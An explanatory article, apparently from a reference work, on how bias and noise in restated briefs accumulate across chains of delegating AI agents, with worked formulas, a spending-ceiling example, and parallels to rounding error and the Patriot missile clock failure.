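# Systematic bias and random noise as sources of error in long chains of AI delegation

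## Delegation chains and the two kinds of error

An AI agent is a large language model that works toward a goal by calling tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reading what they return. Many agents can also start other agents and give them part of the work. A *delegation chain* is a sequence of agents in which each receives its task from the one before and restates it for the next. Because every agent rewords the task, the last agent's version may differ from what the person at the start had in mind. Statisticians call these differences bias when they go in the same direction at every step, and noise when they vary randomly. Bias and noise build up at different rates as a chain gets longer.

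### How agents delegate

The usual reason to delegate is that a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long research or programming task soon fills that window with search results and file contents. Delegation moves the reading into another agent's window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a lead agent (often called an orchestrator) analyses the user's question, makes a plan, and starts several subagents that search in parallel and report back. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that such a team beat a single agent by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation. However, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as an ordinary chat.

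A subagent typically starts with little more than the *brief*, the text its parent wrote for it. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this arrangement formally. A subagent's run depends entirely on the brief, and the subagent cannot see the main agent's history. The main agent sees the subagent's final report but none of the steps behind it. Lan and colleagues found that subagents given a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or re-investigate facts the main agent had already confirmed. Their system therefore makes the main agent explain why the subtask matters, what it has established, what remains uncertain, and which directions it has already tried.

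Commercial products follow much the same pattern. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an ordinary subagent sees neither the user's conversation nor the files that the main agent has read. According to the product's documentation, it works from a message in which Claude summarises the task. In its guide for developers who build on the same software, Anthropic advises them to include in that message every file path, error message and decision that the subagent needs. Most subagents do also load the standing instruction files that a user keeps with a project, and one kind, called a fork, inherits the whole conversation. The assumption that an agent knows only its brief is therefore a simplification, but it is nearly accurate for ordinary subagents.

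Even one handoff can go wrong. Anthropic's lead agent at first wrote short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model acting as orchestrator, for the release year of a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met*. GPT-5 instead briefed a second agent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met". The second agent answered 2015, which is correct for the song but doesn't answer the user's question.

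Stojanovska and colleagues also measured how delegation across one handoff affected accuracy, averaging over four models and four sets of factual questions. For facts older than the models' training data, a single agent with web search and an orchestrator that had to delegate both scored 0.77. For newer facts, the single agent scored 0.75 and the delegating system 0.66. Distorted briefs account for only part of that gap, because the orchestrator also could not see failed page visits that a single agent would have noticed and worked around.

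Chains grow longer when subagents also delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), an agent can pass subtasks to new copies of itself, the copies can do the same, and the model decides at each step how to specify the subtask. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, describes planning agents that create tasks for workers and can start sub-planners for particular areas of a codebase. Claude Code by default lets subagents nest three levels below the main conversation, so the deepest agent works from an instruction that three agents have worded in turn. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, stops at one level unless the user changes the setting. OpenAI's manual page, *Subagents*, recommends keeping that limit unless the user specifically needs recursive delegation. OpenAI cites cost, delay and predictability as its reasons and does not mention distortion of the task.

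Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) produce longer chains differently in *Harness as a Language*. When an agent's context window fills up, the agent hands the rest of its task to a new subagent, which does the same when its own window fills. They tested this on StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a college semester in 1,284 consecutive tasks and takes a typical code-writing agent 3,000 to 5,000 model calls. The history of such a run overflows the window several times, and each overflow adds an agent to the chain. However, their template passes the original inputs down the chain unchanged, and each agent writes only a new summary of progress and a list of next steps. Designers can therefore choose how much of a brief each agent restates, even in a long chain.

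### Layers, depth and deviation

The *principal* of a delegation chain is the person whose wishes the chain should serve. A *layer* is one agent together with the restatement it makes, and the *depth*, d, is the number of layers an instruction has passed through. If a client tells agent 1 what she wants, agent 1 briefs agent 2, and agent 2 briefs agent 3, then the brief that agent 3 reads has depth 2. Agent 3 adds a layer only if it writes a brief of its own. If it does the work instead, its mistakes are mistakes of execution, which are a separate matter.

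The *deviation*, D, is the signed difference between what the current brief asks for and what the principal wanted, measured on a stated scale. If a client sets a spending ceiling of $100,000 for a project and a brief further down the chain gives it as $96,000, the deviation is −$4,000. If the brief gives $102,000, the deviation is +$2,000. Deviation does not measure how well an agent carried out the brief. An agent that stays within $96,000 has followed its instructions perfectly, just as the agent that looked up the song did.

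The sign matters because errors can cancel only if they have opposite directions. Suppose one layer lowers the client's $100,000 ceiling by $3,000 and the next raises it by $3,000. The signed errors sum to zero, and the ceiling is back at $100,000. Someone who recorded only the sizes would count $6,000 of error and could not tell from those records that the errors had cancelled.

Asking whether errors cancel makes sense only for features of a brief that vary along a scale, such as budgets, deadlines, the number of sources to consult and, less precisely, the breadth of a task or the strictness of a rule. Many changes to a brief have no direction. If a request for a novel becomes a request for a song, there is no opposite mistake for a later agent to make. A later agent might restore the novel by checking the original request, but that would be a correction, which random errors can't be relied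 on to supply. Lost requirements raise a similar difficulty.

Errors can cancel on one scale but not on another, so we also need to say which scale we are using. If the client's $100,000 ceiling is cut by 10% and then raised by 10%, it ends at $99,000, even though the percentages sum to zero. Ratings are even harder to work with. If a panel grades the strictness of a rule from 1 to 7, nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 5 to 6, so a shift up and a shift down may only appear to offset each other. Dollars avoid this problem, which is the main reason for working with a spending ceiling.

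### Bias and noise in a single layer

If one agent is given the client's instruction many times, the briefs it writes will probably differ. Anthropic reports that its agents behave differently from run to run even when the prompts are identical. The average deviation that the layer adds is its *bias*, b, and the standard deviation of what it adds is its *noise*, σ. The simplest model of a chain also assumes that the noise is independent from layer to layer, so an unusually low figure from one agent doesn't help predict whether the next will err high or low.

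The distinction between bias and noise is an old one in statistics, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, brought it to a wide readership in *Noise*, a book about human judgement. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* introduces it with teams of five friends at a shooting arcade. Each team shares one rifle, and each member fires one shot. A biased team's shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, so a further shot would probably land in the same area. A noisy team's shots are widely scattered, so they give little help in predicting where the next one will land.

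The two quantities combine by a simple rule. Write the deviation after one layer as D = b + e, where e is the random part, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Squaring gives D² = b² + 2be + e². Averaged over many runs, the middle term vanishes, because e averages to zero and b is a constant. The average of e² is σ² by definition. So

mean squared error = b² + σ².

Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that this equation is completely trivial and yet extremely important. In a single judgement, bias and noise of the same size add equally to the error, so an organisation that reduces only bias leaves much of its error in place. Kahneman suspected that noise is often the larger problem. He gave the example of an insurance company whose executives expected underwriters judging the same case to differ by about 10%. The actual figure was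 about 55%.

Applying this to AI agents requires some care. Kahneman was most interested in noise between people who hold the same job. In a delegation chain, the variation may instead come from one model answering the same prompt differently on different occasions. The equation is just arithmetic, so it holds in either case. Kahneman also uses "bias" for the psychological mechanisms that push a person toward a particular mistake, while in the equation it means only the average error. For example, a habit of rounding budgets down to be safe would be a mechanism, and the resulting average shortfall in dollars would be the bias in the equation.

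The equation also depends on measuring error by its square, which makes a $4,000 mistake count sixteen times as much as a $1,000 one. The average size of the error, ignoring signs, does not split so neatly into two parts. A client might reasonably care about something else, such as whether the final figure falls within an acceptable margin. Squared error is still the natural place to start, because it shows what share of the error each source contributes.

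Return to the client's $100,000, and suppose that each layer restates the ceiling $1,000 too low on average, with a standard deviation of $3,000. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. In the notation above, b = −$1,000 and σ = $3,000. The simplest layer that fits them writes $96,000 half of the time and $102,000 the other half. Its mean squared error in squared dollars is

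1,000² + 3,000² = 1,000,000 + 9,000,000 = 10,000,000,

and the square root of that, about $3,162, is the typical size of the error. Bias supplies 10% of the squared error and noise the other 90%.

An engineer who tested this handoff would have little reason to suspect bias, because in the two-value version half of the briefs come out too high and half too low. A single brief couldn't reveal the bias either. As Kahneman observes of human judgements, noise is a statistical property of a collection, and it makes no sense to ask whether a particular $96,000 is the product of bias or of noise. Even an engineer who knew the exact figures would probably leave the bias alone. Removing it completely would reduce the typical error from $3,162 to $3,000, or about 5%, while removing the noise would reduce it to $1,000.

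For a single handoff, then, it is sensible to conclude that the layer is noisy and to try to make its briefs more consistent. That diagnosis may not hold for the brief produced by a chain of ten or fifty such layers.

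## How bias and noise grow with depth

Each layer in a chain starts from the previous layer's figure and adds its own error. Bias pushes these errors in the same direction, so the average deviation grows in proportion to the number of layers. Random errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of layers. A bias that hardly matters in one handoff can therefore cause most of the error at the end of a long chain.

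### Adding up the layers

As before, a layer adds a shift of b + e, its bias plus a random part. Suppose that every layer has the same b and σ, that the random parts are independent, and that each layer passes on all of the deviation it receives. After d layers the deviation is

D = db + R,

where R is the sum of the d random parts, e₁ + e₂ + … . Each random part averages zero, so R does too, and the average deviation is db.

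The variance of D, which measures how widely D scatters around that average, is the average of R². Expanding R² gives d squares, such as e₁², and cross-products, such as 2e₁e₂. Each square averages σ², and the cross-products average zero because the layers are independent, so e₂ averages zero whatever the value of e₁. The variance of D is therefore dσ², and its standard deviation is σ√d.

Squaring D as a whole gives d²b² + 2dbR + R². The middle term again averages zero, which leaves

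mean squared error = d²b² + dσ².

With d = 1 this is the equation for a single layer.

The two-value layer from the spending example illustrates this result. It writes a ceiling either $4,000 lower or $2,000 higher than the one it received, with equal probability. Two such layers turn the client's $100,000 into $92,000 a quarter of the time, $98,000 half of the time and $104,000 a quarter of the time. The average is $98,000, so the bias has doubled. In thousands of dollars, the squared distances from that average are 36, 0 and 36. Weighted by their probabilities, they give a variance of 18, twice the 9 of a single layer.

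Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. If the layers differ, say because different models write the briefs, db becomes the sum of their biases and dσ² the sum of their variances. If each layer changes the ceiling by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, the changes multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum. A cut of 1% a layer leaves about $77,800 after 25 layers, while a cut of $1,000 a layer leaves $75,000. Other assumptions matter more, because the laws change if layers undo part of the deviation they receive or if the bias varies between tasks or runs.

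The square-root law also requires errors to be recorded with their signs. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer chains of questions using a search tool and a financial-data tool. They scored each response from 0 to 1 by its distance from the correct facts and added up the scores. The total rose linearly, by about 0.5 per tool call, in chains of 10 to 60 calls. This is not by itself evidence of bias, because pure noise would also produce a straight line. Distances have no sign, so their total can only rise. If unbiased layers each moved the client's ceiling by $3,000, up or down at random, the sizes of the moves would add up to $75,000 after 25 layers, while the ceiling itself would typically be only $15,000 off.

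Fan and colleagues also prove that if the influence of earlier responses fades, the total error after T calls probably stays within a margin of order √T above its expected value. The margin describes only the scatter around that expected value, which itself rises steadily with T. The resulting upper limit was loose in practice. For ten calls by Qwen2-7B, one of the models tested, it was 9.15 out of a possible 10, while the measured total was 5.26. The experiment is good evidence that the amount of error grows steadily, but it doesn't show how much of that error was in the same direction.

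### The crossover depth

Accumulated bias and accumulated noise contribute equally when d²b² = dσ². Dividing both sides by db² gives the crossover depth,

d* = σ²/b².

A layer whose noise is three times its bias has a crossover depth of 9, and one whose noise is ten times its bias has a crossover depth of 100. The share of the mean squared error that comes from bias is d²b² divided by d²b² + dσ², which simplifies to

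bias share = db²/(db² + σ²) = d/(d + d*).

In the spending example, where b is −$1,000 and σ is $3,000, the figures develop as follows.

| Depth | Accumulated bias (downward) | Accumulated noise | Typical error | Share of squared error from bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $3,162 | 10% |
| 4 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $7,211 | 31% |
| 9 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $12,728 | 50% |
| 25 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $29,155 | 74% |
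| 49 | $49,000 | $21,000 | $53,310 | 84% |

At depth 25, removing the bias would reduce the typical error by 49%, from $29,155 to $15,000, compared with a 5% reduction for a single handoff. Removing the noise would reduce it by 14%, to $25,000. The bias is also much easier to see at that depth, because only about 5% of the briefs from a chain of 25 two-value layers are above the client's $100,000, instead of half.

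Making each layer more consistent reduces total error at every depth, but it also means that bias overtakes noise at a shallower depth. If an engineer halves the noise to $1,500 and leaves the bias at $1,000, the crossover depth falls from 9 to 2.25. Work on consistency therefore has diminishing returns in a long chain, because bias makes up a growing share of the remaining error.

Many chains are too short for this to matter much. At Claude Code's default limit of three levels, bias would supply 25% of the squared error in the example. Chains that grow by handing work over whenever a context window fills could more easily pass the example's crossover at nine layers. However, that crossover is based on invented figures. If each layer's noise were only one and a half times its bias, the crossover would come between the second and third layers.

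### Briefs with many quantities

A real brief sets many quantities at once, such as a budget, a deadline and a number of sources to consult. Suppose it sets n of them, and the client can express a shift in any of them as a cost in dollars. Each layer adds independent noise of size σ to every quantity, while the bias affects only the spending ceiling. The total deviation is the straight-line distance between the brief and what the client wanted, so its square is the sum of the squared deviations. On average that is

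d²b² + dnσ²,

because each quantity contributes a dσ² of its own. The crossover depth becomes nσ²/b². With ten quantities it moves from 9 layers to 90, and at depth 9 the bias supplies only 9% of the squared distance.

The longer crossover applies when all ten quantities matter equally. If the project's success depends on the ceiling alone, noise in the other nine quantities is harmless and the crossover depth is 9 again. If success depends only on the deadline, the bias in the ceiling never matters. If success depends on a randomly chosen mixture of the ten, that mixture contains, on average, a tenth of the squared bias and the noise of one quantity, so the crossover stays near 90. Bias therefore becomes important early only if success depends on a small number of quantities and the bias affects those quantities.

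The factor n disappears if every quantity is biased. With a bias of $1,000 in each of the ten, the squared bias and the squared noise are both ten times larger, so the crossover depth returns to 9. An agent that shifted every number in a brief toward caution would come close to this case.

These results also affect which measure to use. A score that compares whole texts works much like the ten-quantity distance, so it could show mostly random variation in a chain whose spending ceiling was falling steadily.

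### Crossing a limit

A client may care less about the typical error than about whether the brief stays within bounds. Suppose her project becomes unworkable if the ceiling falls from $100,000 to $80,000, but a higher ceiling does no harm. Her tolerance, B, is then $20,000, on the low side only. If agents along the chain act on what they read, the first crossing of the limit is what matters. An agent that sees $78,000 may cancel a supplier, and a later layer that raises the figure won't undo the cancellation. This is a first-passage problem, the mathematical term for finding when a varying quantity first reaches a given level.

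With bias alone, the ceiling falls by the same amount at every layer and reaches the limit after B/|b| layers, which is 20 in the example.

Noise alone has no fixed timetable, so the useful figure is the median, the depth by which half of all chains have reached the limit. Imagine that a chain moves in steps small enough to land on the limit instead of jumping past it. From there an unbiased chain is equally likely to move either way. At any later depth, then, half of the chains that have touched the limit are beyond it and half are back inside. The share of chains that have touched the limit by depth d is therefore twice the share that are beyond it at depth d, and it reaches one half when a quarter of all chains are beyond. A quarter of a normal distribution lies more than 0.6745 standard deviations below its average. The standard deviation here is σ√d, so B = 0.6745σ√d, and

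median depth = (B/(0.6745σ))².

For a tolerance of $20,000 this is about 98 layers, against 20 for bias alone.

Whether bias or noise reaches the limit first depends on the size of the tolerance. Doubling the tolerance to $40,000 doubles the depth at which bias reaches it, to 40 layers, but quadruples the median depth for noise, to about 391. The two depths are equal when B = 0.455σ²/b, which is about $4,100 in the example. Noise tends to reach the limit first only when the tolerance is smaller than this.

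The figure of $4,100 is only a rough guide, because a real chain has a whole number of layers. If noise shifts the ceiling by exactly $3,000 at each layer, it has an even chance of reaching a $3,000 limit at the first layer, but needs eight layers for an even chance of reaching a $4,000 limit. Bias alone would take three layers to reach the $3,000 limit and four to reach the $4,000 limit. With shifts of this size, bias therefore becomes the faster of the two once the limit exceeds $3,000.

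In practice, bias and noise act together. Under the small-step approximation, chains in the example take 20 layers on average to reach the $80,000 limit, with a standard deviation of about 13 layers, and half reach it by about layer 16. An upper limit of $120,000 is just as far from the client's figure, but only about 1% of chains would ever reach it, because the bias lowers the ceiling.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, applies the same mathematics to a related question: how long a delegated AI system can run before its quality becomes unacceptable and a human has to intervene. Azevedo treats the quality of the output as a quantity that declines at a steady rate, called the drift, and also fluctuates at random. The average time to the threshold is

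autonomy time = buffer/drift.

The buffer is the best quality the system can sustain, minus the lowest acceptable quality, minus an allowance for the complexity of the workflow. The formula B/b applies here with time in place of layers. Random fluctuation makes different runs reach the threshold at different times, but it doesn't change the average time.

One of Azevedo's examples is a partly reconstructed software-delivery workflow that handled 2,400 items. Its sustainable quality is about 0.86. Subtracting the minimum quality of 0.75 and a complexity allowance of 0.046 leaves a buffer of 0.064. A drift of 0.012 per unit of time would use up that buffer in about 5.3 units.

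Azevedo also tested the formula in simulations, varying the drift across two orders of magnitude. If the autonomy time is inversely proportional to the drift, a plot of one against the other on logarithmic axes should have a slope of −1. The measured slope was −0.99, although the formula overestimated the times by about 20%. Azevedo presents the tests as internal checks because the simulator rests on the same assumptions as the formula. The tests are weak evidence about real agents, and they track the quality of a running system over time rather than the deviation of a brief over successive layers.

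The formula also fails when there is no drift. As Azevedo notes, the average time for noise alone to reach a one-sided limit is infinite, even though the median is finite and grows with the square of the distance. The average is infinite because some runs wander away from the limit and take extremely long to come back. Without bias, half of the chains in the spending example would reach the $80,000 limit by layer 98, but about 5% would still be inside it after 10,000 layers. An average across simulated chains would mostly reflect how long the experimenter let them run, so it is better to report the median.

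A software error in a Patriot air-defence battery followed the B/b formula closely. On 25 February 1991 the battery, at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office report, traced the failure to the battery's timekeeping. Its computer counted tenths of a second from start-up and converted the count into a decimal number with only 24 bits of precision. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains that the conversion slightly truncated the clock's values. Truncation always errs in the same direction, so the error was pure bias. It grew from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours.

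The radar used this clock to predict where a missile would appear next, so the area it searched shifted away from the target, by 55 metres after 8 hours and 687 metres after 100. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. They warned users about very long run times but did not say how many hours were too long, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

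Over 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million ticks, with an error of less than a ten-millionth of a second per tick. If errors of that size had been independent and random in sign, their total would typically have been about 1,900 times smaller (the square root of 3.6 million). The search area would then have moved by about 36 centimetres instead of 687 metres.

### Rounding error as a precedent

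The Patriot's clock is an extreme case of a common problem. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round the results of most arithmetic operations, and each step in a long calculation uses the rounded result of the step before. Since the first electronic computers, mathematicians have tried to predict how rounding errors accumulate. Their predictions depend mainly on whether the errors have a common direction.

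If u is the largest relative error that one operation can make, the traditional worst-case bound on the error of a calculation with n operations is about nu. The error gets that large only if every operation's error has the maximum size and the same sign. A long-standing rule of thumb replaces n with its square root, because errors of mixed sign partly cancel. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Higham and Mary, 2019) gave this rule a rigorous basis, assuming only that the individual errors are no larger than u, average zero, and are independent. The total error then stays within about λ√n × u with a probability that depends on the choice of λ and is at least 97.8% for λ = 3.

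The proof holds for any n and does not require the errors to be normally distributed or similar to each other, so the inequality behind it also applies to short chains of dissimilar agents. Suppose 25 different models each restate the spending ceiling without bias, and none ever moves it by more than $3,000. The total error could reach $75,000, but the probability that it exceeds $45,000 is at most 2.2%.

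Rounding is not random, since the same operation on the same numbers always produces the same error. Higham and Mary quote the computer scientist William Kahan's view that random variables may still be a useful model of it. Their experiments mostly support him. In one, they multiplied pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and added the products, for lists of up to about 100,000 pairs. The error grew with the square root of the list's length. It stayed within the bound in all but one of 5,000 runs, even with λ set to 1.

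Higham and Mary also found cases in which the square-root law fails. When they extended the list to 100 million pairs, the error followed the law for roughly the first million and then grew much faster. The running total had become so large that adding another small product often left it unchanged after rounding, and these losses were all in the same direction. The calculation had acquired a bias partway through, which a test on the first 100,000 pairs would have missed. Similarly, an engineer who measures the bias of the first few layers in a delegation chain and applies the result to the whole chain is assuming that later layers behave the same way.

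The law also failed when every pair in the list was identical. Adding the same amount repeatedly produces the same rounding error until the total crosses a power of two, so the errors reinforce each other for long stretches. *IAS15* (2014), which describes a program for simulating planetary orbits, gives the similar example of a vector that steadily grows or shrinks through rounding when a program repeatedly rotates it by the same angle. Letting the orbit program's time step vary slightly made its rounding errors more random. A delegation chain in which one model follows the same prompt at every layer is also repetitive, so its errors may be less independent than those of a chain of different models.

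Errors can also keep the same sign for a while and then change it. *A wider state, not wider arithmetic, for single-precision time integration* (2026) describes rounding errors that form such runs, and the runs add up like a random walk. Suppose the random part of the deviation keeps its value for L layers at a time. A chain of d layers then contains d/L runs, each of typical size Lσ, so their typical total is Lσ × √(d/L) = σ√(dL). Runs of four layers would double the accumulated noise and move the crossover in the spending example from 9 layers to 36.

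*Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) allows for rounding errors that do not average zero in practice. Its bounds use both the average and the variance of the errors, much as the formula d²b² + dσ² does. Another approach is to change the arithmetic so that the errors do average zero. Connolly, Higham and Mary prove in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that stochastic rounding achieves this. Ordinary rounding to the nearest thousand turns $96,400 into $96,000 every time. Stochastic rounding gives $96,000 with a probability of 60% and $97,000 with a probability of 40%, which averages $96,400. Each result is noisier, but repeated rounding no longer pushes the figure in one direction. This can reduce the total error in a long calculation, because the added noise grows only with the square root of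 the number of steps.

Astronomers detect bias by how fast error grows. A simulation of the Solar System may take billions of time steps, and total energy should stay constant, so any change in it is an error. If rounding is unbiased, the energy error grows with the square root of the number of steps, a relationship called Brouwer's law. Faster growth, such as a linear rise, indicates a bias in the program, as *Revisiting high-order Taylor methods for astrodynamics and celestial mechanics* (2021) explains.

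Rein and Tamayo (2015), in *WHFast*, applied this test to several programs by simulating the Sun and the four giant planets. In three older programs, the error eventually grew linearly. This linear growth dominated after 100 orbits of Jupiter in one program, but only after 10,000 in the other two, where a larger constant error had hidden it until then. Rein and Tamayo traced most of the bias to inaccurate solutions of the equation for an orbit and to the conversion between coordinate systems. Their own program performs both steps more carefully, and its error followed the square-root law.

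A program that passes this test on one problem may fail it on another. *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (2022) reports another test of Rein and Tamayo's program, on a system of only the Sun and Mercury. The error grew with the square root of the number of steps, but when the researchers added a correction for general relativity, a bias appeared and the error grew linearly.

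## Measuring how much of a layer's error is bias

In the planetary simulations, the same program could be unbiased on one problem and biased on another. An agent's bias may likewise depend on its task. For example, it might trim every conference budget and pad every construction budget. These biases cancel out when averaged across tasks, but not within a single chain, because every layer restates the same task. An engineer measuring how much of a layer's error is bias therefore needs more than the overall average.

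### Three levels of systematic error

The bias b in the previous sections is the same for every task. Bias can also differ between tasks but recur whenever a chain runs the same task, which is *task-level bias*. *Run-level bias* differs even between runs of the same task, but persists through a single run. For example, the first agent might happen to add "keep costs tight" to its brief, and each later agent might copy the phrase and lower the ceiling a little further.

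Write t for the task-level bias and r for the run-level bias. Both average zero, since b already contains any lean that all tasks share. Their standard deviations are τ (tau) and ω (omega). Each layer then shifts the ceiling by b + t + r + e, and only e changes from layer to layer. After d layers the deviation is

D = d(b + t + r) + R,

where R is again the sum of the random parts. If t, r and the random parts are independent, squaring D and averaging as before gives

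expected squared deviation = d²(b² + τ² + ω²) + dσ².

Bias at all three levels therefore accumulates in proportion to depth d, so its contribution to the squared deviation grows as d². The crossover depth becomes σ²/(b² + τ² + ω²).

Suppose that b and ω are zero, τ is $1,000 and σ is $3,000. Each layer might lower the ceiling by $1,000 on one half of the tasks and raise it by $1,000 on the other half. After 25 layers, the average ceiling is $75,000 for the tasks that drift downward and $125,000 for those that drift upward. The crossover is still at depth 9, and the typical error at depth 25 is still $29,155, as it was when every task drifted downward. But the average over all tasks is $100,000, so an engineer who checked only that average might wrongly conclude that the chain was unbiased.

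Run-level bias is the limiting case of the streaks of same-signed rounding errors described earlier. When a streak lasts for the whole chain, the accumulated noise is σd, which grows linearly with d, as bias does.

### How much agents vary between runs

Even a single model gives inconsistent answers to the same prompt. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt to two small models 20 or 30 times. Among other settings, she varied temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words. A temperature of zero should in theory remove the randomness, but the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs was still 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. When Nicholson also varied the wording of the prompt slightly, the figures rose to 0.57 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every answer was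 distinct.

The reworded prompts are probably the better guide to a delegation chain, where each agent reads a brief that another agent has phrased in its own way. But Nicholson compared only the wording of the answers, and two briefs can set the same ceiling with hardly any words in common, so her results don't provide an estimate of σ.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports ten runs of each of 19 tasks that required several tool calls. Agreement between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for details such as search queries, date formats and the phrasing of messages. A figure in a brief is arguably more like one of those details than like the sequence of tools.

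Separating the variation that comes from the task from the variation that comes from the run is harder. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected data that help in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or 60,000 runs in all. Setting the temperature to zero again did not make the results repeatable. One agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run.

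Another agent, built on the DeepSWE-preview model, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts, and only 0.5% of them all five times. If the task had completely determined the result, both figures would have been 34.4%. The agent actually solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times. Some tasks were therefore consistently easier for it than others, but the outcome also depended heavily on the run.

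Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and that these early differences grew into different strategies. Such early divergence could produce run-level bias. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) instead reports that agents drift step by step away from the sequence of tools that successful runs tend to use, a pattern it found in all 11 model families examined. Estimating ω would require evidence that the errors within a run lean in one direction on a scale such as dollars, and neither result provides it.

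### A measuring procedure

To separate the levels, an engineer needs many tasks, several runs of each task, and the signed deviation at every layer. Subtracting the previous layer's deviation from a layer's own gives the shift that layer added. With m runs per task and d layers per run, she can calculate four statistics.

| Statistic | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Average of all shifts (the grand mean) | b |
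| Variance of the shifts within a run | σ² |
| Variance of the run averages within a task | ω² + σ²/d |
| Variance of the task averages | τ² + ω²/m + σ²/(md) |

The extra terms are there because an average of noisy shifts is also noisy. In the spending example, noise alone would give the average shift in a 25-layer run a standard deviation of $600. Only variation beyond that is evidence of run-level bias. The engineer can estimate ω² by subtracting σ²/d from the third statistic, and then τ² by subtracting the remaining terms from the fourth.

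If she skips part of the design, she can't distinguish some of the levels. With one run per task, she can't tell task-level bias from run-level bias. If she keeps only the final briefs, she can't tell run-level bias from noise. For example, independent noise of $3,000 a layer gives the final ceilings of nine-layer chains a standard deviation of $9,000, and a run-level bias of $1,000 a layer with no noise gives the same figure. She could tell these two cases apart from the layer records, because the shifts within each run would vary with noise but would all be equal with bias.

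Statisticians call this kind of calculation a random-effects analysis of variance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a version of it to separate real differences between agent configurations from run-to-run noise. It also warns against pooling the raw scores of several tasks, because differences between tasks would then look like differences between configurations. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* uses simpler tests but acknowledges that a model with tasks as random effects would have been more appropriate.

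Even a careful estimate of b applies only to the setup that produced it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more items, prompt wordings and repetitions shrinks the random part of an error, but not the effect of choices that stay fixed, such as the model, the temperature and the scoring method. A thousand runs with one model could therefore give a precise estimate of a bias that another model doesn't share.

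The layer records also show how fast error grows. If the engineer plots the mean squared deviation against depth on logarithmic axes, the slope is the growth exponent. It is 1 for pure noise and 2 for pure bias. For a mixture, differentiating the formula for the expected squared deviation gives

growth exponent = 1 + d/(d + d*).

The second term is the share of the squared error that comes from bias, now counting all three levels, so an exponent of 1.5 means that bias and noise contribute equally, even if the grand mean is zero. In the spending example, the exponent is 1.1 at depth 1, 1.5 at depth 9 and about 1.74 at depth 25. The exponent can't show which level the bias comes from, so the engineer still needs the variances in the table. This interpretation also holds only if each layer passes on all of the deviation it receives.

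### How many runs are enough

Suppose first that only b and σ are present. N chains of depth d contain dN layer crossings, and each crossing is an independent measurement of b with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of their average is σ/√(dN). To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% significance level, the engineer needs b to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). The number of crossings is therefore

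dN = 2.8² × σ²/b² ≈ 7.84d*.

The spending example needs 71 crossings. Three chains of 25 layers would supply them, as would 71 single handoffs if every layer behaves like the first. A crossover depth of 100 would require 784 crossings. In both cases, eight chains that reach the crossover depth are about enough. Estimating σ from the same data raises these numbers slightly.

Task-level bias makes b harder to measure. Three chains that run the same task estimate b + t, and adding layers or repetitions will not separate the two. If τ is $1,000 in the spending example, the engineer needs about 11 tasks with one 25-layer chain each, which is 275 crossings instead of 71. With single handoffs, she needs 79 tasks. Even with unlimited repetitions of each task, she would need at least eight different tasks.

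Measuring the bias of one task requires running it repeatedly instead. With ten runs of nine layers, the estimate of the task's total bias has a standard error of $316 if there is no run-level bias, so a bias of $1,000 would be easy to detect. A run-level bias with a standard deviation of $1,000 would increase the standard error to $447. Bjarnason and colleagues similarly recommend a power analysis before comparing two agents, because a difference of two or three percentage points between single runs may be noise.

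### Evidence from *The Hot Mess of AI*

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of language models into bias and variance, and found that the share due to variance rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. This appears to contradict the argument that bias comes to dominate long chains.

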